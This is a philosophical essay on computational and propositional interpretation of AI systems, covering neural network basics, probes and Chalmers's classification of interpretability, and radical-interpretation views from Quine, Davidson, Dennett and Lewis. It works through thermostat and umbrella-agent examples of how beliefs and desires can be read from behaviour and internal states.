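# Computational and propositional interpretation of AI systems: from the workings of a neural network to its beliefs, desires and intentions

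## Three ways to explain what an AI system is doing

There are two familiar ways to explain what an AI system is doing. An engineer can describe how its parts turn an input into an output, without mentioning beliefs or goals. A user can say that the chatbot thinks the meeting is on Tuesday, or that it wants to finish the job. A third, less familiar way is to try to work out what the system believes, wants and intends from facts about its computation, together with relevant facts about its surroundings. The philosopher David Chalmers named this computational interpretation in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

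The difference matters most when something could go badly wrong. As Chalmers points out, a system that believes a war has broken out is very different from one that has war as its goal. Yet an observer who looked inside either system might find only that it was processing something about war.

### Neural networks in brief

The systems at issue are mostly neural networks, and in particular language models, the networks behind chatbots. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, give a short account of how they work. A network consists of layers of simple units, or "neurons", with connections between them. Each connection has a number attached, its weight. A unit takes the numbers that arrive from the layer before, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and puts the total through a fixed function *f*:

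activation = *f*(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

The unit then passes this activation to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed afterwards, whatever the input. Activations exist only while the network is processing an input, and each new input produces new ones.

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It is first trained to predict the next token. Given "To be or not to", for example, it should assign a high probability to "be". After each prediction, an optimisation procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, over millions or billions of examples. Inside the model, each token starts as a vector (a list of numbers) that takes no account of context. As the vectors pass through the layers, an operation called attention adds some information from the other vectors to each one. In "The student chose the class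 because it was easy", the vector for "it" comes to carry information about the class. After this initial training, developers train the model further on sample conversations and on responses that people have ranked, so that it answers questions instead of just continuing the text.

The objective that shaped a system is not a complete description of what the system now does. A network might get good at continuing records of chess games by memorising many of them or by keeping track of the board. The training objective is the same either way, so finding out which happened means examining the trained network. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that such a system only predicts tokens and that talk of its beliefs is therefore a mistake. This inference treats the objective as a complete description, and it also leaves out the later training.

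Researchers have two main tools for doing that. One is a probe, a small classifier that reads a chosen property from a network's activations. For example, a language model should continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun is singular. To find out whether the activations encode that the subject is plural, researchers collect activations from many sentences whose subjects they know to be singular or plural, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and then test it on new sentences. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

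A network may carry this information without using it. To show that the network uses it, researchers need to change the activations, say by erasing the information about grammatical number and leaving the rest alone, and see what changes downstream. Millière and Buckner describe experiments of this kind in which models became worse at matching verb to subject, which is strong evidence that the models had been relying on the information.

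### Propositional attitudes

Philosophers call beliefs, desires and intentions propositional attitudes. A proposition is, roughly, what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, which can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006, revised 2023) gives a standard form for attitudes to propositions, "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life. Someone else may fear or doubt the same thing.

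Belief and desire are the two central cases, and philosophers often distinguish them by "direction of fit". A belief ought to match the world, so Ahmed is mistaken if he believes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life and it does not. If he only wants this to be true, he may be disappointed, but he has not made that kind of mistake. Chalmers adds intention, such as intending to eat lunch soon, and supposition, which is taking something as given for the sake of argument, as when someone supposes that it rains today and concludes that the match is off.

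Belief also has a numerical counterpart called credence, or degree of belief, which runs from 0 (certainty that a proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Credence is commonly defined in terms of betting. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay at most 75 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the restaurant is open and nothing if it is closed, so their credence that it is open is 3/(3+1), or 0.75. How credence relates to plain belief is less clear. A person with one ticket in a large lottery may have a credence of 0.9999 that the ticket will lose and still treat the matter as open, while firmly believing other things with less confidence.

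Attitudes also differ in whether they are active. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, Harry thinks plaid ties are hideous, but the thought rarely crosses his mind. His belief is *occurrent* when he is thinking about it. The rest of the time it is *dispositional*, meaning that he still has it and the right circumstances would bring it out. Chalmers extends the distinction to neural networks, where occurrent attitudes would be in the activations and dispositional ones in the weights. So if a language model has anything like the belief that Paris is the capital of France, the weights hold it permanently, and a question about France briefly activates it.

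The mapping is rough, as Chalmers says. Suppose a user mentions a nut allergy at the start of a long conversation. This doesn't change the model's weights. The information is in the text of the conversation and in the activations that the model computes from it, and it may go unused for pages until the user asks for a recipe. Until then, the attitude seems occurrent because of where the information is held, but dispositional because the information isn't being used.

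### Chalmers's classification

Chalmers treats the search for propositional attitudes as one kind of interpretability, by which he means explaining what an AI system is doing in terms people can understand. These explanations are for scientists and researchers. He uses "explainability" for a separate task, such as telling a patient in plain words why a program produced a certain diagnosis.

Interpretability divides first into behavioural work, which analyses a system's inputs and outputs, and mechanistic work, which analyses what happens between them. Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that inputs and outputs alone are a poor guide. The horse Clever Hans, for example, tapped his hoof fourteen times when asked for seven times two, but he knew no arithmetic and was picking up unintended cues from his handler and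 the crowd. Grzankowski also argues that when a child passes a psychological test, we credit the child with intelligence partly because we already know that children's brains work much like adults' brains. We lack that background knowledge about a language model, so the same test result supports a weaker conclusion.

I would not want to conclude from Hans that behaviour is useless, however, and neither should the reader.

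The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions of the test and found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer, which showed that the horse was not working it out himself. Friedman and Duede (2026) likewise argue for testing behaviour in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They hold that methods for finding beliefs or desires inside a system are too fragile on their own, and that researchers should combine them with severe tests of behaviour across many contexts.

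Mechanistic work divides into algorithmic and representational interpretability. Algorithmic interpretability is the study of what procedure a network runs. For example, when a language model is given "ABABA" and predicts "B", certain components called attention heads find an earlier "A" and pick up the token that came after it. Representational interpretability is the study of what a network's internal states stand for. A pattern of activity might stand for Paris, or for cats, much as the symbol "2" stands for the number two.

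Finally, representational work is either conceptual or propositional. Researchers in conceptual interpretability look for concepts, such as *cat* or *Golden Gate Bridge*, while those in propositional interpretability look for attitudes to whole propositions, such as believing that the Golden Gate Bridge is large. Chalmers gives an example of why concepts are not enough. Suppose researchers find that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active in a system. The system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", since both contain those concepts. Even if researchers also found *not*, they wouldn't know what it applied to. The arrangement of concepts matters too, since "Jerry loves Paul" and "Paul loves Jerry" contain the same concepts but mean different things.

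We can know the whole proposition that a system represents without knowing the system's attitude toward it. If a system represents that people of a certain group are often refused loans, a bank would want to know whether the system believes this, aims at it, or merely supposes it while working through a problem.

The word "mechanistic" is broader in this classification than it once was. Chris Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of circuits, groups of connected units that together carry out some computation. In the founding article, *Zoom In* (2020), Olah and colleagues promised "meaningful algorithms in the weights of neural networks". According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), Olah wanted to set this work apart from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that matter most to an image classifier's decision. The label then spread to work on language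 models and to almost any study of a network's internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four current uses, ranging from the strictest, which requires a claim about causes, to the loosest, which covers all of AI interpretability.

Some researchers want to narrow the term "mechanistic interpretability" again. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves it for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable, which excludes research that looks for human concepts in a network. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) use the term more broadly in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. For them, it covers both taking a network apart to ask what role each component plays and starting with a role to look for the components that fill it. A probe for a belief starts with the role, so it counts as mechanistic only in this broader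 sense, which is the one Chalmers uses.

### Mechanism, evidence and result

Mechanistic explanation explains how a system's internal parts produce its output, and it need not mention beliefs or goals. Computational interpretation works out a system's propositional attitudes from computational facts and relevant environmental facts. Propositional interpretation is any interpretation that attributes propositional attitudes to a system, whatever evidence it starts from.

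The computational facts about a neural network are its structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history, and the algorithm it runs. Environmental facts, such as what the system's inputs come from or what its training data described, lie outside the system but may be relevant to what its states are about.

Successful computational interpretation is one way of doing propositional interpretation, because the first is named for the evidence it starts from and the second for what it delivers. Chalmers's classification can obscure this relationship by making propositional interpretability a subdivision of mechanistic work. He grants in a footnote, however, that some work on representation never looks inside the system. People also ascribed beliefs to one another long before anyone could examine a brain.

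Chalmers calls computational interpretation a "third project". The other two are interpretation from behaviour, which Donald Davidson proposed, and interpretation from all the physical facts, which David Lewis proposed. Mechanistic explanation is not one of them, since it does not attribute attitudes such as beliefs and desires. Computational facts leave out much of the detail in the physical facts. For example, if the same network runs on two makes of chip, the weights and the algorithm stay the same while many physical facts differ.

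The word "computational" can also mislead. The neuroscientist David Marr held that one can study any information-processing system at three levels, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies his scheme to language models. The *computational level* concerns what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The *algorithmic level* concerns the representations and steps that approximate that solution, and the *implementation level* concerns how a physical system carries them out. Marr's example was a cash register. Shoppers expect the total to be the same whatever order the items are scanned in, and expectations like this correspond to the rules of arithmetic. One can therefore say what the register computes, and why, without opening it.

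Ku and colleagues illustrate this sort of analysis with a language model. Because training rewards the prediction of likely text, a model should do better when the right answer is a common string, even on tasks where that ought to make no difference. The results for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, fit this prediction. When counting the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. The prediction came from the training objective and didn't require inspecting the model's weights. Computational interpretation in Chalmers's sense uses exactly the facts that this analysis leaves out. Ku and colleagues put representations at Marr's algorithmic level and the study of units and circuits at his implementation level.

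### One thermostat, three descriptions

A thermostat is simple enough to show all of this at once. John McCarthy (1979) used one in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* to argue that machines can have beliefs, and he admitted that he did so partly to provoke people who thought such talk sloppy. His thermostat turns the heat on when the room is a degree below the set temperature, turns it off when the room is a degree above, and leaves it alone in between. In Chalmers's example, the reading is 60 degrees and the target is 70. Suppose that the thermostat is electronic and keeps both numbers in memory.

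A mechanistic explanation of a thermostat describes how its parts turn on the furnace. The electrical resistance of a sensor varies with temperature, and a circuit converts the resistance into a number, 60, and stores it. The number 70 is already stored elsewhere because someone turned the dial. A processor compares the two numbers and, because the first is more than one degree below the second, closes a switch that turns on the furnace. This explains why the furnace comes on without referring to beliefs or goals.

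Computational interpretation starts from the thermostat's two stored numbers and the rule that compares them, then adds facts about the surroundings. The first number rises and falls with the room's temperature, and the switch controls a furnace that heats the room. The second number stays fixed, and the device acts to make the room match it. This is the difference in direction of fit between belief and desire, so it is reasonable to conclude that the thermostat represents the room as being at 60 degrees and aims for it to be at 70. Chalmers counts these as "generalized" propositional attitudes, which are belief-like and goal-like states that do not require a mind.

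A propositional interpretation is that pair of attitudes: the thermostat represents *the temperature is 60 degrees* as true and aims to make *the temperature is 70 degrees* true. Someone could reach the same interpretation from other evidence, without opening the casing. A lodger who noticed that the heat came on below 69 degrees and went off above 71 would also conclude that the thermostat was aiming at 70.

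Behaviour would not always be enough, though. A second thermostat might have a sensor that reads five degrees too high and a dial set to 75. In a room at 60 degrees, it would store 65, compare that with 75 and turn on the heat. It would switch on and off at the same room temperatures as the first, so the lodger's notes would be the same for both. Someone could tell them apart by looking at the stored numbers. Given what the numbers on the dial mean, the second thermostat mistakes a room at 60 degrees for one at 65, and it is aiming at 75.

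McCarthy noted that we have some choice about which attitudes to ascribe even to a thermostat. The simplest scheme gives it three possible beliefs (that the room is too cold, too hot or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. A slightly richer scheme gives it one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be. McCarthy did not think either was clearly better in general, but an engineer needs the richer one when the thermometer may be wrong, as with the faulty sensor. He would still say that a thermostat knows the temperature after someone has cut its wires to the furnace, because saying so might help with the repair.

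McCarthy conceded that we can understand a thermostat without ascribing beliefs to it. Ascribing them is more useful when we consider thermostats as a class, because the same beliefs and goal apply to different designs. The mechanistic explanation, however, has to be rewritten for an older model, which may have no stored numbers, only a strip of two metals that bends as the room cools. But McCarthy did not think that a thermostat which believes the room is too cold must understand the concept of "too cold". He wrote that the internal structure of the sentence "the room is too cold" "is a part of our language, not its."

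## Solving for beliefs and desires from other facts

The lodger worked out the thermostat's target from when the heat came on. Philosophers have asked how much someone could work out about a person in the same way, starting with no knowledge of what the person believes, wants or means. They call this the problem of radical interpretation. Its main versions come from W. V. O. Quine, Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett, who disagree about what evidence the interpreter may use and what they have to find.

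### Quine's linguist

Quine (1960), in *Word and Object*, imagined a linguist trying to translate the language of a people whom no outsider has met. The linguist may use only what reaches a speaker's senses and what the speaker observably does. From this evidence, the linguist tries to write a translation manual, which pairs each sentence of the unknown language with a sentence of the linguist's own.

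A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a guess, then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations to see whether the speaker agrees. The linguist has to know which answer means yes to do this. Suppose the answers are always "evet" or "yok". The linguist can repeat the speaker's own remarks back to him, and if the speaker usually replies "evet", that is probably the word for yes.

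Quine used these tests to define a kind of meaning that involves only stimulation and response. The "stimulus meaning" of a sentence consists of the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. To check that a stimulation prompts the answer, the linguist asks the question before and after it and looks for a change. Quine spoke of stimulations instead of rabbits because a good fake rabbit would also prompt assent.

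"Gavagai" and "Rabbit" may have the same stimulus meaning, but that doesn't settle what "gavagai" refers to. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that a second linguist could translate it as "undetached rabbit part". Wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of one, so the speaker's answers fit both translations. Quine concluded that two translation manuals can fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still conflict with each other. He thought there was no fact about which one is right. The same problem arises for probes, since a probe that detects rabbits in a network's activations would score exactly as well as one that detects undetached rabbit parts.

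Quine also excluded the evidence that computational interpretation relies on. "To look deep into the subject's head would be inappropriate even if feasible," he wrote. He was studying language as a social practice, which people learn from one another without seeing anyone's brain, and he wanted to avoid the peculiarities of one person's nerves and history. This is a good reason to leave brains out of a theory of public meaning, but a much weaker one to ignore the inside of a system when the question is what that system believes. The thermostat with the faulty sensor behaved just like the working one, and the fault could be seen only in its stored numbers.

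### Davidson's interpreter and Dennett's predictor

In a 1973 article, Davidson adopted Quine's set-up but changed the evidence. His interpreter begins with the sentences a speaker holds true and the circumstances in which the speaker holds them true. From these the interpreter has to work out both the speaker's beliefs and a theory of meaning, which gives the conditions under which each sentence of the language is true.

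People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, which makes it difficult to work out either one. A man who says "It is raining" under a clear sky may be wrong about the weather, or he may use "raining" to mean something else. Davidson's solution was to assume that speakers are mostly right in the interpreter's view, and to work out meanings on that basis. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. If people hold "Es regnet" true when, and only when, it is raining near them, the sentence probably means that it is raining.

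Chalmers treats Davidson's project as interpretation from behaviour, but Davidson starts from the sentences a person holds true, and holding a sentence true is already an attitude. According to Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, he thought he could start there because an interpreter can know that someone holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it expresses. That seems reasonable for people but is harder to accept for language models, because a chatbot that writes "The moon is made of cheese" may be writing a story that a user asked for. To tell which sentences it holds true, an interpreter would already need to know something about its beliefs or aims.

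Dennett, most fully in *The Intentional Stance* (1987), required only that an interpretation successfully predict a system's behaviour. The interpreter treats the system as a rational agent and works out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose. The interpreter then predicts that it will act in ways that would get it what it wants if its beliefs were true. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an online essay, contrasts this with Dennett's "design stance", predicting that a thing will behave as designed. Someone playing against a chess program usually knows nothing about its code, but can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and can see the board. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts well is a believer in the full sense, so the interpreter doesn't need to confirm the result by looking inside.

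How well the strategy works on chatbots is partly an empirical question. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether language models' outputs are stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. They also mention, without pursuing it, the possibility that language models differ so much from existing minds that there is no determinate fact about how our concepts apply to them. This differs from Quine's worry that too many translations fit the linguist's evidence, because there may be no set of beliefs and desires that fits a language model well.

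### Lewis's Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, allowed the interpreter far more evidence. The interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound he absorbs, the state of every particle in his body, his whole physical history, and what would have happened if things had gone differently. From these facts, the interpreter has to work out what Karl believes and desires, and how strongly, expressed both in our language and in Karl's. The interpreter also has to work out what the sentences of Karl's language mean. Lewis uses Pig Latin for Karl's language, so "ownsnay isyay itewhay" means that snow is white.

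To work out a person's beliefs from physical facts, we need principles that connect the two. Lewis proposed six constraints, which he drew from what he called our common-sense theory of persons, a mass of platitudes about how people's beliefs, desires, words, actions and experiences are normally related.

*Charity* requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, in our opinion. Lewis preferred a version that makes allowance for Karl's life over a cruder one that gives him our own beliefs and desires wherever the other constraints allow. If Karl's teachers always told him that whales are fish, the interpreter should attribute that belief to him. More exactly, a single method of learning from evidence should lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence, and roughly to Karl's given his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should lead roughly to our desires given our beliefs, and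 roughly to Karl's given his. Charity rules out beliefs that Karl has no reason to hold, such as the belief that snow is hot if he had an ordinary childhood in Norway.

Under the *Rationalization Principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. If his arm goes up at an auction, he may want a lamp and believe that raising his arm counts as a bid for it. The principle excludes an interpretation on which he wants the lamp but believes that raising his arm will lose it. Lewis hoped to state the principle in terms of decision theory, so that Karl always does what has the highest expected utility for him. The behaviour to be explained is physical movement, such as Karl's arm rising, because calling it a bid is already partly an interpretation.

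The *Principle of Truthfulness* connects Karl's attitudes with the meanings of his words. If "Ionlay!" means that a lion is present, Karl should want to say it only when a lion is present, and should come to believe that one is when he hears it. He should also believe that the people he talks to have the same desire and respond in the same way, and that they expect all this of him. So if Karl and his friends run when they hear "Ionlay!" because they now think a lion is near, an interpreter cannot translate it as "The coast is clear."

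*Generativity* applies only to meanings. An interpreter must be able to state the meanings of Karl's infinitely many possible sentences with a finite set of rules, preferably fairly simple and uniform ones. This rules out a translation scheme in which "ownsnay" means snow in most sentences and coal in a few unrelated ones, just because the exceptions suit the interpreter.

According to the *Manifestation Principle*, Karl's beliefs, as he would express them, should normally show in what he is disposed to say. So unless Karl has a reason for secrecy or deceit, an interpreter cannot hold that he accepts "ownsnay isyay itewhay" if nothing would ever get him to say it. Lewis suspected there should be a matching principle for desires but did not see how to state it.

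Finally, the *Triangle Principle* requires Karl's attitudes to be the same in either language. If "ownsnay isyay itewhay" means that snow is white, then Karl cannot be 90% confident of the Pig Latin sentence and only 30% confident that snow is white.

Lewis admitted that the six principles overlap. He was inclined to work out Karl's attitudes first, by applying Charity and Rationalization to all of Karl's behaviour and treating speech like any other behaviour. He would work out the meanings next, and Manifestation should then hold without further work. He doubted that a method based on Davidson's would succeed, partly because it gave too little weight to non-verbal behaviour. Lewis's order gives us less to check an interpretation against for a chatbot than for Karl, because almost everything a chatbot does is produce text. An AI agent that also edits files and books flights gives us more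 evidence.

### Karl's kind

Lewis later decided that he had stated the problem too individualistically. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) used the example of a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state counts as having a particular ten-digit number in register 17 because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose that in one defective calculator the state doesn't do its usual job. Lewis said that this calculator still has the number in register 17 when it is in that state, because the best interpretation is the one that works best for the model as a whole. He said the same of Karl, whose state might be a desire for fame because of what it does in other people, even if it works oddly in him.

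This explains why it was natural to say that the faulty thermostat mistook a room at 60 degrees for one at 65. In thermostats of that make, a stored 65 stands for 65 degrees. Someone who looked only at the faulty one could at least as reasonably say that its stored 65 stands for 60 degrees, and that it is making no mistake.

It is less clear which systems should count as the same kind as a given neural network. Exact copies have the same weights and so the same oddities. Earlier versions from the same training run may be organised differently, and another developer's model may differ even more. Lewis allowed for this difficulty in Karl's case, holding that Karl's attitudes are indeterminate to the extent that different choices of kind lead to different attitudes and nothing favours one choice.

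### When the evidence is computational

Lewis wanted to know how physical facts determine facts about beliefs and desires. He stressed that this problem was "not any real-life task". Nobody was going to collect all the physical facts about a human being, and his all-knowing interpreter was only a way to dramatise the question.

Chalmers argues that the task is closer to real life for AI systems. A developer can read a network's weights and activations almost completely, and can run the network to find out what it would do under different conditions. The developer can also make a more controlled comparison than Quine's linguist, who asks a speaker "Gavagai?", then shows them a rabbit and asks again. By then the speaker has already heard the question, whereas a developer can put a network back into exactly the same state and run it with and without the rabbit.

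Chalmers mentions the halting problem as a limit in principle. No general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so an interpreter might not be able to find attitudes that depend on whether a computation ever stops. This worry seems remote for language models, which do a bounded amount of computation for each token.

A bigger problem is that Lewis's principles of interpretation come from a theory of persons, and more evidence about the subject doesn't supply them. He thought this theory was partly a definition of belief, desire and meaning, and partly an empirical claim that for nearly every human being, some set of attitudes and meanings roughly fits the principles. That claim's success with people is little evidence that a similar claim holds for neural networks.

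Charity is the one of the six principles that transfers least well to AI systems. The half about beliefs may be usable, because a developer can in principle look up the text a model learned from and ask what it would be reasonable to conclude from it. The half about desires has the interpreter presume that the subject's basic values are much like ours. That is sensible with a neighbour, but with an AI system that may have picked up a harmful goal in training, it would assume an answer to the question that prompted the investigation.

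### The same bets from different beliefs

Even a perfectly rational agent can be hard to interpret. Suppose that an agent always bets as if its credence in rain were 0.8 and its utilities were ordinary. To decide whether to take an umbrella, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by its credence in that outcome and adds up the results. Write *u* for the utility of an option if it rains and *v* for its utility if it stays dry. The option's expected utility is then

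0.8*u* + 0.2*v*

Now suppose instead that the agent's credence in rain is only 0.2, but that every utility in rain is 16 times as large. The expected utility becomes

0.2 × 16*u* + 0.8*v* = 3.2*u* + 0.8*v* = 4(0.8*u* + 0.2*v*)

Every expected utility is four times what it was before, so the ranking of options stays the same. With some invented numbers for the umbrella, the two readings look like this:

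| Credence in rain | Utility with umbrella (rain, dry) | Utility without (rain, dry) | Expected utility with | Expected utility without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6, 8 | 1, 10 | 6.4 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 96, 8 | 16, 10 | 25.6 | 11.2 |

The standard betting test for credence gives the wrong answer if the 0.2 reading is correct. On either reading, the agent will pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. With a credence of 0.2, it pays that much because it values a dollar in the rain 16 times as much as a dollar on a dry day. For any credence *q* strictly between 0 and 1, multiplying the utilities in rain by 4(1 − *q*)/*q* gives the same bets.

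Watching the agent learn doesn't separate its beliefs from its desires either. Suppose that the barometer falls, which is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. An agent with a credence of 0.8 in rain has odds of 4 to 1, which rise to 12 to 1, a credence of about 0.92. An agent with a credence of 0.2 has odds of 1 to 4, which rise to 3 to 4, a credence of about 0.43. The second agent's utilities in rain are still 16 times as large as the first's, and multiplying its new odds by 16 gives 12 to 1, so the two agents still make the same bets.

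The difference still matters to anyone who wants to change what the agent does. If it rains on only 20% of such days, then on the 0.8 reading the agent overestimates the chance of rain, and better forecasts should correct that. On the 0.2 reading its estimate is already accurate, so changing its behavior would require changing what it cares about.

Behaviour that affects the weather, as a bet does not, could separate the readings. Suppose that the agent has its umbrella and can press one button that makes it rain or another that keeps it dry. With ordinary utilities, it should choose dry weather (8) over rain (6). With the enlarged utilities, it should choose rain (96) over dry weather (8). But to use this test, an interpreter must already assume that the agent believes the buttons work as labelled.

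Suppose engineers look inside the agent and find a stored 0.8 that rises when the barometer falls, along with stored values of 6 and 8 for having the umbrella in rain and in dry weather, and that the agent combines them as the formula describes. This seems to favour the 0.8 reading, but a defender of the 0.2 reading could reply that the stored 0.8 might measure how much rain should count in a decision, combining likelihood and importance, rather than a credence. That quantity would also rise when the barometer fell, and changing it by hand would shift the agent's bets in the same way.

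Uses of the number that don't involve payoffs would be better evidence. If the agent uses the same stored 0.8 to predict how often it will see wet streets, importance has no obvious role in the calculation, and 0.8 looks like a credence. The interpreter still has to assume that the number represents the same thing when the agent predicts as when it decides, and that a state which follows the evidence and guides predictions is belief-like. Defending the second assumption requires a theory of content.

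A network that has learned only to choose might also not represent likelihood and value separately, and store only a final score for each option, such as 6.4 and 2.8. A complete record of its activations would then be consistent with both readings.

Lewis's constraints help more here than the stored numbers alone. Rationalization doesn't distinguish the two readings, because both make the agent perfectly rational. But if the agent has seen 100 days like this one and it rained on 80 of them, Charity favours a credence of 0.8 and ordinary utilities, so its two halves agree. If it rained on only 20 of those days, the halves conflict, because the reasonable credence would require the strange utilities. The interpreter would then have to decide whether the agent is bad at learning or has unusual concerns, and Charity has no rule for weighing one against the other.

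### Goals and competence

In the umbrella case, the interpreter could assume that the agent was rational. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes how someone behaves and tries to infer the reward function behind it, a rule that gives a number to each possible action in each situation. People are irrational in systematic ways, so the program also has to infer a "planner", which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limitations.

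Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer knows exactly how the person would behave in every situation, so the difficulty they find does not come from a lack of data. A planner *p* and a reward function *R* are compatible with a pattern of behaviour π when *p*(*R*) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behaviour. The one-line proof is that, for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and always produces π.

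They then construct three simple pairs that fit any behaviour. The first has a reward of zero for everything and a planner that produces the behaviour regardless of the reward. The second gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the largest immediate reward. The third reverses both parts of the second, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else, and a planner that always takes the smallest immediate reward. Under a pair like the third, a strong chess player wants to lose but chooses moves that make losing less likely.

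Armstrong and Mindermann find that Occam's razor does not rule out such interpretations. They measure the simplicity of a pair, made up of a planner and a reward function, by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and the absurd pairs are among the simplest. Constructing them takes very little code once the behaviour is known, whereas a sensible account of a person has to describe all their biases. Reversing both the planner and the reward function of that sensible account adds almost nothing to its length. They claim this result only for "reasonable" programming languages, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is a single character.

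Some ambiguity about rewards is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the order of preference unchanged. Lewis likewise fixed the zero and the unit of Karl's desires arbitrarily. But the sign matters, because a machine that tried to help the chess player by following the reversed rewards would help them lose.

This theorem is about behaviour, but a network's internals can rule out some of the absurd pairs. If engineers change a stored reward and the network acts differently, its planner was not ignoring rewards. Such an intervention can't rule out the upside-down reading. Suppose a network stores a number for each action and picks the action with the highest number. We can call these numbers rewards and say the network pursues the highest reward, or we can put a minus sign in front of each, call the results rewards, and say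 it pursues the lowest. Both describe the same computation, so no intervention could distinguish them.

We can rule out the second description by applying the principle that a system's goals are the things it tends to bring about when its beliefs are true. Armstrong and Mindermann call such principles normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. They add that people often agree about who is being irrational, which suggests that people already share many of these assumptions. We can read Lewis's constraints as an attempt to write some of them down.

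### Whether there is one right interpretation

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, raises the old worry about indeterminacy against Chalmers's proposal for thought logging, a running record of an AI system's attitudes. It targets interpretivism, the view that a system's attitudes are whatever the best rationalising interpretation gives it. It argues that several incompatible sets of attitudes may satisfy every constraint equally well, even when the constraints cover the agent's internal organisation as well as its behaviour. There would then be no unique sequence of beliefs and desires to record, and the log's contents would depend on the interpreter's prior choices. It concludes that one must either reject interpretivism or justify strict constraints of ideal rationality or behaviour.

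The abstract has no worked case, but the umbrella example provides one, at least for bets. It shows that ideal rationality would be the wrong constraint to rely on, because both readings describe an agent that maximises expected utility and learns correctly from evidence. To separate them, a constraint would have to go beyond consistency, to what it is reasonable to believe on given evidence or reasonable to want.

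J. R. G. Williams takes roughly this line in *The Metaphysics of Representation*. Chalmers describes the view as combining interpretivism about thought with teleosemantics about perception, on which what a perceptual state represents depends on what it evolved or was selected to respond to. On Williams's account, the correct interpretation is the one that makes the subject most reasonable, which takes more than consistency. For the umbrella agent, an interpreter would first use the theory of perception to establish that the agent has seen the barometer fall, and could then ask what it is reasonable to believe after seeing that. The answer might well select one credence. The account is harder to apply to a language model, because it is unclear what the model perceives besides text, and it is harder still to use the account to work out what the model could reasonably want.

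Lewis was more confident that the problem could be solved. He accepted that Karl's sentences might allow more than one grammatical analysis, and that no interpretation may fit all the constraints perfectly, so that different compromises are equally good. The confused desires of a compulsive thief may be an example. But he refused to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he wrote, this would only show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

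This reply is weak as an argument because nothing could count against it, and Lewis himself called it a credo. It is more useful as advice to keep looking for more constraints. For example, Rationalization left the umbrella agent's credence open, but Charity settled it given that the agent had seen 80 wet days out of 100. However, the reply assumes that there are always more constraints to find. Centuries of common sense about people may well contain them, but we have no comparable common sense about neural networks.

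The philosopher Kirk Ludwig gives Davidson a different reply. He thinks the case for indeterminacy depends on treating belief and desire as purely theoretical concepts, whose only content is their role in making sense of behaviour. But we also apply these concepts directly to ourselves. Someone carrying an umbrella can usually say whether they expect rain or just hate getting wet, without first studying their own bets. If so, there is a fact about which interpretation is correct, even when both fit everything the person does. This reply helps less with a chatbot, which may say it expects rain because it has some access to its own states or because people often write such things.

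An interpreter can also accept some indeterminacy. In his postscripts, Lewis suggested two ways to describe Karl if several interpretations tie for best. We can credit him only with the attitudes that all of them share or, more daringly in Lewis's view, with every attitude in any of them. For the umbrella agent, the daring option gives a credence in rain of both 0.8 and 0.2, which is no use to an engineer. The cautious option is more informative. On both readings, the agent prefers to take the umbrella and regards rain as possible but not certain. The readings differ on whether it thinks rain is more likely than not, so a cautious record would leave that out.

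## Establishing the computational facts

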